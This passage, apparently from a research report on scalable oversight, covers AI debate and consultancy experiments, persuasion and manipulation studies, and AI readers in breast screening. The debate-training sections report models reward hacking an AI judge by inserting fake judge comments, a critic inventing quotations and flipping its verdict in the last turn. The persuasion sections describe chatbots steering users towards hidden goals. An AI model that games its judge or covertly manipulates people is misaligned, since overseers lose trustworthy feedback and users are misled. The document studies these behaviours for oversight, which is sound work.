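Neither experiment measured the noise floor, but Rahman and colleagues' data hint at it. In 31 of 225 sessions (14 percent), participants dropped an answer that the consultant was defending. They changed their verdicts after 26 percent of the debates, so ordinary wavering could explain a good part of those changes. In Carro and colleagues' study, people questioned the consultant live but only read the debates, so the two conditions differed in format as well as in the number of advisers.

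### When the consultant contradicts the judge

Rahman and colleagues also report on 223 sessions in which the consultant argued against the judge's first answer. The consultant was right in 83 of them, and judges switched to its answer in 62 (75 percent). It was wrong in the other 140, and judges still switched in 71 (51 percent). So only 62 of the 133 switches (47 percent) were right. When the consultant opposed a right answer, judges with mainstream beliefs gave it up in 61 percent of sessions, compared with 39 percent for skeptics. Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement frequently triggered resistance, but judges switched in 60 percent of all 223 sessions.

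The 47 percent figure depends heavily on the experiment's design. The researchers gave the consultant the wrong answer about half the time, while the judges alone were right 61 percent of the time, so when the two disagreed, the consultant was usually wrong. An AI adviser in actual use would normally be right more than half the time.

The switching formula shows roughly how much this matters. Suppose judges still accepted right advice 75 percent of the time and wrong advice 51 percent of the time, and the consultant's errors were independent of theirs. If the consultant were right 65 percent of the time, 63 percent of the switches would be right, the same share as for all verdicts changed after debate. If the consultant were right 85 percent of the time, 84 percent of the switches would be right. A verdict changed after advice from one accurate consultant can therefore deserve more trust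 than one changed after a debate.

Debate offers some protection when the overseer doesn't know how good the adviser is. In these experiments the debaters argued for assigned sides, so the judges' results didn't depend on how often the underlying model would have been right.

### Confidence, votes and discussion

Consultancy made people more confident but not more accurate. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 with consultancy and from 58 to 68 with debate.

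Rahman and colleagues measured how well judges' confidence matched their accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if wrong). Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. After consultancy, an overseer would therefore have done better to assign every answer a 50 percent chance of being right than to rely on the judges' reported confidence.

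People who are more confident in their verdict after reading a debate are somewhat more likely to be right. In Carro and colleagues' experiments with individual and group judges, 61 percent of all verdicts given after a debate were right, compared with 74 percent of those given with a confidence of at least 75. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75 percent, and just 28 percent of the verdicts met it. An overseer could use such a threshold to choose cases for adjudication, but about one in four of the verdicts accepted would still be wrong.

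Judges' confidence before the debate is less useful for deciding whether to restore an unaided verdict. In Rahman and colleagues' data, judges lost 12 percent of the right answers they had held with low confidence and 13 percent of those held with high confidence after debate. After consultancy, they lost 41 and 27 percent.

If several people judge the same debate, the overseer can count their votes or let them discuss it. Carro and colleagues tried both. They formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate and took each group's majority answer, which was right in 43.1 percent of groups before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. Giving more weight to confident people raised the post-debate figure to 65.3 percent. The researchers formed these groups afterwards from existing data, so this isn't an independent test of debate.

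Discussion didn't improve people's verdicts overall. After reading a debate, 127 people discussed the question in small online groups for three to ten minutes. Thirteen changed their verdicts during the discussion, six for the better and seven for the worse. An overseer seems to learn very little from a verdict that changes because colleagues disagreed, at least when everyone has read the same arguments.

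### AI systems as judges

AI companies can't pay people to read a debate about every answer a model gives in training, so they would often have to use another AI system as the judge. Carro and colleagues found that this works less reliably than using human judges. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent after reading debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that could be chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

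The larger models probably knew most of the facts already, so the debaters had little to teach them. The small ones may have been too weak to evaluate the arguments. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, tested AI judges on code and logic and reached a compatible conclusion. Debate helped if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the answer in response to the criticism instead of taking the critic's word for it. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message.

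AI judges don't always do worse than people. In a study by Rahman and colleagues, GPT-4o was right 69.8 percent of the time after debates, about as often as the human judges, who were right 70.1 percent of the time. Its accuracy was 78.5 percent when the researchers told it to judge as a person with a particular background and set of beliefs about COVID-19, and also told the debaters about that person.

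### Debaters that exploit a judge's blind spots

Nobody had trained the debaters in the human experiments to beat these particular judges. A debater rewarded for winning could learn which mistakes people regularly make and argue in ways that prompt those mistakes. An opponent can supply evidence that an adviser with a stake in the outcome leaves out, but can't do much to help a judge who misreads it.

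Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a talk on work at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that debate is vulnerable whenever judges err systematically. Random errors are less of a problem because asking the same question several times averages them out. Suppose judges systematically get one small question in 100 wrong, and any of a thousand such questions could settle a debate. A debater that knows its judges well can then choose from about ten questions they get wrong, and repeating the question won't correct the error.

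The institute's post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a defence for cases where people are wrong on at most a small share of questions, ε, but nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and the other, Bob, argues that it is false. Bob may overrule the human answers to any questions he chooses, up to a share ε of all questions. With ideal debaters, Alice can then win only if her argument holds no matter which human answers, up to that share, are wrong.

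The difficulty is the phrase "all questions". As the post acknowledges, people might be wrong on 1 percent of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could end up asking strange questions, almost all from that 1 percent. A reader raises the opposite worry in a comment, that the questions relevant to any one dispute are such a tiny share of the total that Bob could overrule them all, and even true claims would lose. The replies suggest estimating ε by giving larger teams of experts more time to answer some of the questions, or raising ε until the system stops being useful and then reducing it a little.

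Voudouris proposes juries as a partial remedy. If each juror is wrong 20 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is wrong only about 10 percent of the time. But on a question where 70 percent of people share a misconception, a majority of three is wrong 78 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for a single juror. A debater looking for blind spots would prefer questions where most people share a misconception. An overseer therefore needs jurors who make different mistakes, which is harder to arrange than adding more jurors.

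The evidence on diverse panels comes from AI judges. Carro and colleagues instructed each judge to start from a true or a false belief about the general topic, then let panels discuss the debates they had read. In panels of seven judges that mixed different models and invented personal backgrounds, accuracy rose from 58.3 to 64.3 percent during discussion. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, it fell from 50.9 to 48.1 percent. In panels of three copies, a judge who was outvoted two to one gave up a right answer 26 percent of the time and a wrong answer 18 percent of the time. In diverse panels of three, outvoted judges gave up right answers 19 percent of the time and wrong answers 26 percent of the time. The researchers varied the models and the backgrounds together, so either could be responsible. They did not test whether diverse panels of people resist a debater that is trying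 to exploit them.

Debaters can also share a blind spot. Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, shows in a mathematical model that debate between systems with identical training data is roughly equivalent to using one AI evaluator. Two copies of an AI model can still argue opposite sides of a question, as they did in Carro and colleagues' study, but they won't mention a fact that the model hasn't learned.

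### What happens when AI systems train on debates

Training tests these worries because it rewards debaters for whatever persuades the judge. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, reported the first clear success. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, have since tried debate training with stronger models at Google DeepMind. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge supplies the rewards. Reward hacking means getting high rewards by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task well.

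The researchers trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. The model in training wrote a solution as Alice and then criticized it as Bob. The judge voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in favor, and Bob's was the share against. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

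Without Bob, Alice's rewards kept rising while the accuracy of the solutions peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell. Alice learned tricks such as inserting fake comments from the judge, which appeared in about 90 percent of solutions by 30 percent of the way through training. With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed there, and the judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones for much longer. Training directly on the right answers gave 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between that and Alice's peak without Bob.

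Bob also learned tricks. In early trials he wrote ever longer critiques and won almost every time, so Kenton and colleagues limited him to between 50 and 150 words. The limit kept the game balanced but may also have stopped him from explaining subtle errors. Some prompts told him to confirm correct solutions, but he stopped doing so because attacking them brought him more reward. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob easily swayed it by inventing quotations and writing in capitals.

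In a smaller experiment, reported in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) used easier mathematics problems and a weaker judge. The solutions became more accurate as training went on, but the judge rejected more and more of the correct ones. In the longer version of the debate, the critic learned to call a solution correct in its first turn and wrong in its last, when the other side could no longer reply. Wells and colleagues suggest penalizing critics for baseless objections, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained debaters in a related game, and those debaters also settled on strategies that exploited weaknesses in the system evaluating them.

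A dishonest critic may be acceptable to people who train AI systems. In a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that they keep only Alice's first answer after training, so Bob can lie as long as Alice's answers improve. An overseer deciding what to do about a changed verdict can't be as tolerant, because a critic that persuades a judge to reject a correct solution has caused a harmful change. Better solutions after debate training are therefore no evidence that the judge's changed verdicts are better.

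All the judges in these training experiments were AI systems, so we don't know how people would fare against debaters trained this way. An overseer who wants to use such debaters could mix in questions with known answers and measure how often people abandon a correct unaided verdict after hearing both sides. With untrained debaters, this typically happened to about 15 percent of correct verdicts. If the share rose with further training, that would suggest the debaters were learning to exploit their judges.

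## Value judgments and persuasion, where there is no answer key

Many of the judgments that AI companies collect have no right answer, even in principle. Suppose a rater compares two chatbot replies to a man whose wife has just died, and prefers the gentler one. An AI adviser points out that the gentler reply leaves out the deadline for claiming a widower's pension, and the rater switches to the blunter one. The overseer can see that the verdict changed but can't look up which reply is better. With no gain in accuracy to measure, the formulas for how often a changed verdict is right don't apply.

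### Whose view is the standard

One position is that the rater's own view is the standard. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the intuition behind it, that the goals by which we judge a person's life must not be completely alien to that person's own goals. On this view, a change in the rater's judgment after AI advice is suspect, because the overseer may have learned only what the adviser argued for and not what the rater prefers.

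But the rater may not have had a settled view. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asks which preference an AI system should follow if a person's moral preferences change significantly over time. Some of the change may be noise, and some may come from the person working out what they think. A rater who had never considered what a grieving man needs has little reason to trust their first preference more than their second.

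The opposing position is that a better-informed view is a better guide. Philosophers have developed this idea into ideal-adviser theories, on which a person's good is whatever a fully informed version of that person would recommend. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes Peter Railton's version from "Moral Realism" (1986). Railton imagines an actual person, A, and an idealized version of him, A+, who has unlimited imagination, complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his situation, and faultless reasoning about how to reach his goals. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want in A's actual circumstances, which can differ from what A+ wants for himself. For example, A+ knows the way home and doesn't need a map, but if A is lost, A+ would want him to look for one.

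On this theory, the rater seems right to switch, because A+ would also know about the pension deadline. But a real adviser supplies only some of the facts. If the man had already claimed the pension, the rater might return to the gentler reply after learning that too. So learning more does not always bring a rater closer to the view of A+.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the whole approach is unworkable. One difficulty is that some lives feel as they do partly because the people living them know of no alternative. Someone who has sampled every way of life can't know what it is like to be a villager who has never imagined leaving, so it is unclear how A+ could compare that life with others.

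Connie Rosati raised another objection in 1995. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review, she argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Full information might change A so much that A+ cares about different things, and A would then have no obvious reason to follow A+'s advice. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (2025) adds a new criticism and notes that some philosophers think a theory of welfare needs no idealized person at all.

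Sobel's objection matters less for small decisions than for whole lives, since a person can see why a pension deadline is important without having lived every life. Rosati's objection is more relevant to an overseer, because if an adviser has changed what a rater cares about, the rater's new opinion is poor evidence that the adviser helped.

### How the change came about

A middle position is that the legitimacy of a change depends on what caused it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes between learning and genuine value change, such as drift, which leaves a person's preferences different but no better informed. The rater who learned about the deadline still wants a reply that helps the man.

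Suppose the adviser had instead told the rater that every caring person chose the blunter reply, and the rater had switched out of embarrassment. The record would be the same, but the rater would have learned nothing about either reply.

In rational persuasion, the adviser gives relevant facts and sound reasons, which the person can examine and reject. In manipulation, the adviser deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. These working definitions follow *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026). The researchers count manipulation as a harm even when it fails or leads to a good choice, because it doesn't respect the person's right to think the matter through. The European Union's AI Act prohibits such techniques only when they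 cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

Researchers disagree about whether manipulation must be covert. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, define AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. The philosopher Michael Klenk called manipulation "sometimes hidden, always careless" in the title of a 2022 article. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) lists hidden intent as one feature of manipulation but does not require every feature to be present. If manipulation must be covert, an overseer can end it by disclosing the adviser's aim, but the adviser could still shame, guilt-trip or scare the rater into agreeing with the reply it openly favors.

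Manipulation is hard to recognize in a transcript, even with an agreed definition. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to find manipulative tactics in conversations. The model was 95 percent accurate on clear examples but only 57 percent accurate on a set of difficult ones. When Smith and colleagues had two people label the same 100 chatbot replies, the two labelers agreed only moderately.

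### Influence measured against a baseline

Without an answer key, researchers can still measure how far advice moves people by comparing them with similar people who didn't receive it. Akbulut and colleagues did this with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Some gave their opinion, on a scale from 0 to 100, on questions such as whether the police should use live facial recognition in public. Others divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky fund, or chose between two invented health supplements.

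About a third of the participants then read a set of cards that favored one side. The others talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of persuading them towards one side. In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. Finally, everyone gave their opinion again.

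The researchers counted a belief as "flipped" if the participant began on the opposite side from the cards or the AI and crossed the midpoint. They counted it as "strengthened" if the participant began neutral or on the same side and moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, such as from 60 to 80. The table gives the share of opposed participants whose belief flipped.

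| Topic | Cards, no AI | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The baseline matters because many people changed sides after reading a few cards. On public policy, an overseer who saw only the 49 percent might credit the AI with all of it, although its advantage over the cards was 18 points. The AI also influenced what people did on policy, where 40 percent of those who talked to the manipulative version agreed to sign a petition for the side it favored, compared with 34 percent of those who read the cards. On health, the AI without instructions to manipulate did no better than the cards. Participants found it less knowledgeable and more repetitive on that subject, and the health cards were unusually persuasive.

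This baseline involved no AI, but the judgments weren't unaided because the cards were also one-sided. The 18 points are therefore the difference between the effects of a conversation and slanted reading. The conversation's effect could be larger compared with no information at all. The researchers also had no group that simply answered twice, so we don't know how much answers would vary on their own.

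In other studies, everyone talks to an AI. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people imaginary dilemmas about purchases or personal conflicts. Each dilemma had four options, and the researchers had decided that one was best and three were harmful. Participants rated the options before and after talking to a neutral assistant, an assistant with a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, or an assistant with the same hidden aim and a list of psychological tactics.

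On personal conflicts, 42 percent of decisions shifted to a harmful option with either manipulative assistant, compared with 13 percent with the neutral one. On purchases, about 60 percent shifted with the manipulative assistants. The paper gives two figures for the neutral one, 28 percent and 36 percent. Because the baseline is a helpful AI, the differences measure the effect of the hidden aim, not of having an AI adviser. The list of tactics made almost no difference to how many decisions shifted. Between 76 and 87 percent of participants called the manipulative assistants helpful, depending on the assistant and the type of dilemma, so an overseer who relied on satisfaction ratings would have missed most of the problem.

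The researchers could call some options harmful only because they had written their own answer key. That is reasonable when an option is a product that doesn't exist, but more open to dispute in the case of a quarrel with a friend, where they classed venting one's feelings as harmful.

Smith and colleagues tested whether labels would protect people from a manipulative chatbot. They had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money, while it secretly steered them towards a harmful belief. For about half of the participants, an interface called DISARM displayed a warning after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. It then labelled each manipulative reply, and participants could click to see the tactic, the words that expressed it and the hidden incentive it might serve.

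Participants without labels moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's belief on a scale from 0 to 100, while those with labels moved 3.3. Both groups became about 11 points more confident in their answers, so confidence again did not show how far participants had moved.

The labels were unusually good because the chatbot had to choose its tactic before writing each reply, and the interface displayed that choice. An overseer of a real system would have to infer the tactics from the text. The researchers tried an automatic classifier, but it hardly agreed with human labellers. They also didn't test labels on an honest adviser, so it's unclear whether participants learned to spot bad arguments or became wary of everything the chatbot wrote. If they became wary of everything, similar warnings would lead them to dismiss good advice too.

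### Open and covert argument about politics

Researchers often test persuasion on political opinions because they can't mark people's reasons for disagreeing as right or wrong. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people in Britain rate their agreement with a policy, discuss it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rate it again. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

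Compared with the control group, the AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points out of 100, while elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for them, moved it by about 8. Of the people who initially opposed the persuader's side, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent across the groups of human persuaders. The AI also raised real donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, while professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence.

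The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people who had heard a larger share of false claims were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had lied. They were responding to apparent evidence without being able to tell whether it was good.

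In ordinary use, a chatbot has far fewer chances to argue. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it. After four weeks of normal use, the chatbot began arguing covertly against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The others kept the normal chatbot, and at the end of the eight weeks, some of them had a single conversation in which it argued openly against their view.

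Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, while a single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The 1-point estimate could be due to chance (95 percent confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), though a more sensitive scale based on three questions did show a very small shift.

The effect was small partly because 40 percent of the people assigned to the covert chatbot never encountered the topic. Even among those who heard its arguments, the estimated effect was about a fifth as large as that of the open conversation. The covert chatbot also said less about basic income, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one. Users still rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

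### What the size of a shift reveals

If manipulation must be covert, the 1-point shift is the manipulative one, and an overseer who investigated only large shifts would miss it. The 21-point shift may be the result of legitimate argument, since people who have thought little about a basic income may have good reason to change their minds after hearing the case against their view.

In the Google DeepMind study, the AI used manipulative tactics in 30 percent of its replies on public policy when told to, and in 9 percent when it had only the hidden goal, but the two versions flipped almost the same share of beliefs. Conversations with more appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to end with a changed belief, although this is only a correlation. Overseers therefore can't tell how much an AI manipulated people from how many beliefs changed.

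The size of a shift does show how much is at stake. If advice changes 21 opinions in 100, an overseer who collects opinions after the advice will get a substantially different result from one who collects them before. A 1-point shift makes little difference to a survey of a few hundred raters, but among a million voters it is 10,000 votes, which could decide a close election.

### Testing a change without an answer key

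An overseer can tell the person how the adviser produced its advice, including its instructions and what it left out, and then ask whether they still endorse the change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) uses the term "reflective endorsement" for a related standard, which is whether people looking back still support how their preferences changed. The rater who switched because of the pension deadline would probably stand by the switch, but the one who switched out of embarrassment might not after learning that the adviser had made up the other raters' opinions.

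Smith and colleagues ran part of this test. After the conversation, they told all participants that the chatbot had been manipulating them and revealed its hidden aim. Both groups then rated its advice lower than before, and on three of five questions the ratings fell more among people who hadn't seen the labels. But participants re-rated only the advice, not the belief, so we don't know how many of the changed beliefs would have survived.

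A person's endorsement of a change of mind is weak evidence if the adviser has also altered their values, because they will judge the change by the new values. Disclosure can also make a sound change look unsound, since people who learn that an adviser was manipulative may reject its good reasons along with its tricks. To allow for this, an overseer could make equally full disclosures about honest advisers and compare how many changes of mind survive in each case.

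Another test is whether the change lasts. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An overseer who recorded opinions right after the conversation would mostly have recorded a temporary change. In a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot that presented a favorable view of social media kept about 60 percent of its effect after three weeks, so the result depends on how long the overseer waits.

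A lasting change isn't necessarily a legitimate one. People may believe a false claim for years if nobody corrects it, and may forget a good argument within a week. Checking whether a change lasts is more useful for ruling out momentary pressure, such as embarrassment or a wish to please the adviser. The overseer should also compare the change with the noise floor for the same period.

The overseer can also test whether an adviser with the opposite aim produces the opposite change. Suppose 40 percent of people support a policy. Support rises to 60 percent in a random group that talks to an adviser who favors the policy, and falls to 30 percent in another random group that talks to an adviser who opposes it. Then at least 30 people in 100 would give a different verdict depending on which adviser they got. If support rose to 60 percent with both advisers, their aims would not explain the rise.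 Both might have mentioned the same important fact, though they could also share a bias.

The open conversations about basic income came close to this test, because the chatbot always argued against the participant's existing view. It moved supporters away from the policy and opponents towards it. A government that used such a chatbot to inform people before a public consultation could therefore get very different results depending on how it instructed the chatbot. This doesn't establish that anyone was manipulated, because both groups heard the arguments they probably knew least well and may have learned something.

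The overseer can separate learning from dependence on the adviser by having each person talk to both advisers, in random order, before giving a final verdict. People who have heard the best case for each side should end up with similar opinions on average, whichever side they heard first. If their verdicts still depend on which adviser they spoke to last, the overseer has good reason not to treat them as settled opinions.

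## Disagreement in deployed systems, and the rules for resolving it

Some institutions already have to act on conflicting judgments every day. In breast screening, two readers often disagree about the same X-ray, and the program must decide whether to call the woman back for more tests. Several programs have tried an AI system as one of the readers, so their records show what people do when only the AI flags an X-ray as suspicious.

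### How breast screening settles a disagreement

In Germany, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, both discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, and they recall the woman if the suspicion persists (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). British programs use arbitration, a further reading that produces the final decision. Some centers send only disagreements to arbitration, while others send every case that either reader wanted to recall (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*).

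Two readers with a consensus or arbitration step find about 37 more cancers per 100,000 mammograms than a single reader, according to the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019). Without that step, a program would have to recall every woman either reader flagged, and most of them would be healthy. But arbitrators also dismiss some cancers. Among the women whose cases reached arbitration in *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, arbitrators recalled 91.2 percent of those with cancer and cleared 52.5 percent of those who were healthy.

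The computer aids of the 2000s came with a different rule. Nover, Jagtap and colleagues (2009), in *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, report that the US regulator required radiologists to interpret a digital mammogram before seeing the computer's marks, and to keep any suspicion the computer had not marked. The marks could therefore add suspicions but not remove them. Readers in a British experiment, *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, also noted any abnormalities before opening the computer's prompts, then recorded anything further they found.

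A reader who follows this rule can change a verdict only from "healthy" to "recall". The aid may cause extra false alarms, but it can't make the reader dismiss a cancer she had already found. The rule makes sense if missing a cancer is much worse than recalling a healthy woman. If an overseer considers it 20 times as bad, a recall is worthwhile whenever the chance of cancer is above 1 in 21, or about 5 percent. A change to "recall" can therefore be a good decision even if such changes turn out wrong nine times in ten. The formulas for helpful and harmful changes don't reflect this, because they count both kinds of error equally.

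The rule works only if readers obey it, and the American radiologists in Stephen Taplin's experiment may not always have done so.

### When only the AI objects

In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial, an AI system joined two radiologists as a third independent reader. If any of the three flagged a case, it went to a consensus discussion. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues report what happened to the 5,489 flagged cases among 54,991 women in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*.

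| Who flagged the case | Cases discussed | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 |

The radiologists dismissed 1,800 of the 1,886 cases that only the AI had flagged. Of the women they recalled after a flag from the AI alone, 22 percent had cancer, compared with 3.4 percent of those recalled after a flag from only one radiologist. The radiologists recalled three times as many women in the second group but found fewer than half as many cancers.

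The radiologists presumably recalled the most suspicious of the AI's cases, so the 22 percent is a poor guide to how many of the 1,800 women they did not recall had cancer. It therefore doesn't establish that the radiologists distrusted the AI and dismissed many cancers. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that Dembrower and colleagues acknowledge the AI's cases may have shown fainter signs of disease. When their paper came out, they had not yet counted how many of the dismissed women later developed cancer.

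The figures are stronger evidence about the cases the AI cleared. Radiologists recalled 623 women whom the AI had not flagged, and 18 of them (2.9 percent) had cancer. If a missed cancer is 20 times as bad as a needless recall, at least some of those recalls were not worthwhile. An overseer who considers a missed cancer 50 times as bad would think a recall worthwhile when the chance of cancer is above about 2 percent, and could defend keeping the rule that the AI may not overrule a radiologist's suspicion.

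Two other studies let an AI system send extra cases for human review. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), German radiologists could see the AI's results only at the consensus conference, after their first readings. In the GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, senior readers reviewed the additional cases the AI flagged.

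| Study | Flagged only by the AI | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD, Sweden | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 |
| Third-reader study, Germany | 861 | 149 (17.3%) | 10 |
| GEMINI, Britain | 1,345 | 55 (4.1%) | 11 |

The German panel recalled these women at about four times the rate of the other two, yet all three programs found roughly one cancer per hundred AI flags. This suggests that recalling many more of the women the AI flagged would not have uncovered many more cancers. The comparison is rough because the programs used different AI systems and screened different women.

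### Cancers among the dismissed cases

Warren and colleagues used old mammograms from two London screening centers. They replaced the original second reader with an AI system made by Google and asked 22 readers, working in pairs, to arbitrate. Because they knew which women had developed cancer in the about three years after the mammograms, they could count the cancers that arbitrators dismissed.

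The arbitrators overruled the AI's recommendation to recall in 2,400 cases. They were right in 2,307 (96 percent), but the other 93 women had cancer or later developed it. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, 28 appeared before the next screening, and 52 were found at the next screening. If a missed cancer is as bad as 20 needless recalls, dismissing all 2,400 women would have been slightly better than recalling them all, since only 3.9 percent had a cancer to find. An arbitrator who could pick out even some of those cancers would do better than either policy.

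Some of the 93 were also less clearly mistakes than they seem. Warren and colleagues knew the cancer's location in 84 of them, and in 36 of those the AI had marked only the wrong places. An arbitrator who looked there and saw healthy tissue had good reason to overrule the AI, even though it was right that the woman had cancer. In another 24 of the 84, the AI had marked only the cancer.

Arbitrators could also compare the new X-ray with earlier ones, which the AI did not analyse. Three quarters of the 93 women had earlier X-rays, compared with about half of all the women whose cases went to arbitration with the AI as second reader. A suspicious area that has not changed in three years is normally reassuring, but here the lack of change may have led arbitrators to dismiss early signs of disease.

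Arbitration removed most of the AI's advantage in finding cancers early. Before arbitration, at least one reader had flagged 32 percent of the cancers that appeared between screenings when the AI was the second reader, compared with 15 percent when both readers were human. After arbitration, the figures were 9 and 6 percent. Replacing the second reader with the AI made little difference to overall accuracy. An overseer who tested only the AI would have expected a much larger benefit than the women would have received.

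### AI that advises the readers

Eisemann and colleagues studied an AI system for reading mammograms among 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites, where radiologists could choose whether to use it for each examination. If a radiologist using the system judged a mammogram unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the software showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

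Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 such alerts they saw (48 percent), and 204 of the women in the accepted cases had cancer. The second radiologist may have flagged some of those cancers anyway. The acceptance rate is much higher than the recall rates in the three studies of AI flags, partly because accepting an alert only sends the case to a conference. The AI was also more selective, rating only 1.5 percent of examinations highly suspicious, while the AI in GEMINI sent 12.4 percent for extra review.

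Screening with the AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, after adjusting for the radiologists' choices about when to use it. The recall rate was about the same. The adjustment matters because radiologists tended to use the AI on easier cases. The AI tagged as normal 59 percent of the examinations they read with it and 53 percent of the others.

MASAI, a Swedish trial, avoided this problem by randomly assigning women to screening with or without AI. The AI decided whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram, and marked suspicious areas for them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women without cancer. This is good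 evidence that the whole procedure works. It can't show how often the AI's marks changed a radiologist's mind, or whether those changes helped, because the AI altered both the number of readers and what they saw.

### Worse mammogram reading, better use of risk scores

American clinics had a worse experience with earlier software. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (2007), by Joshua Fenton and colleagues, compared clinics with and without computer aids. The aids were associated with significantly lower overall accuracy and no significant change in the number of cancers found, according to FDAnews' *Accuracy of Computer-Aided Mammogram Interpretation 'Unclear'* (2007). In the clinics that adopted the software, the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared fell from 90.2 to 87.2 percent, and biopsies rose by about a fifth.

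The old software produced many more false marks than current systems do. American radiologists also usually read alone, so no panel could reject a suspicion raised by a false mark. A European panel that dismisses 95 percent of the cases only the AI flags may miss a few cancers, but it prevents most of the false alarms.

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which calls about possible neglect or abuse to investigate, did better with a faulty tool. From August 2016, software gave them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on government records about the family. It labelled the riskiest cases "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate those. The county later discovered that a technical fault had made some of the scores wrong.

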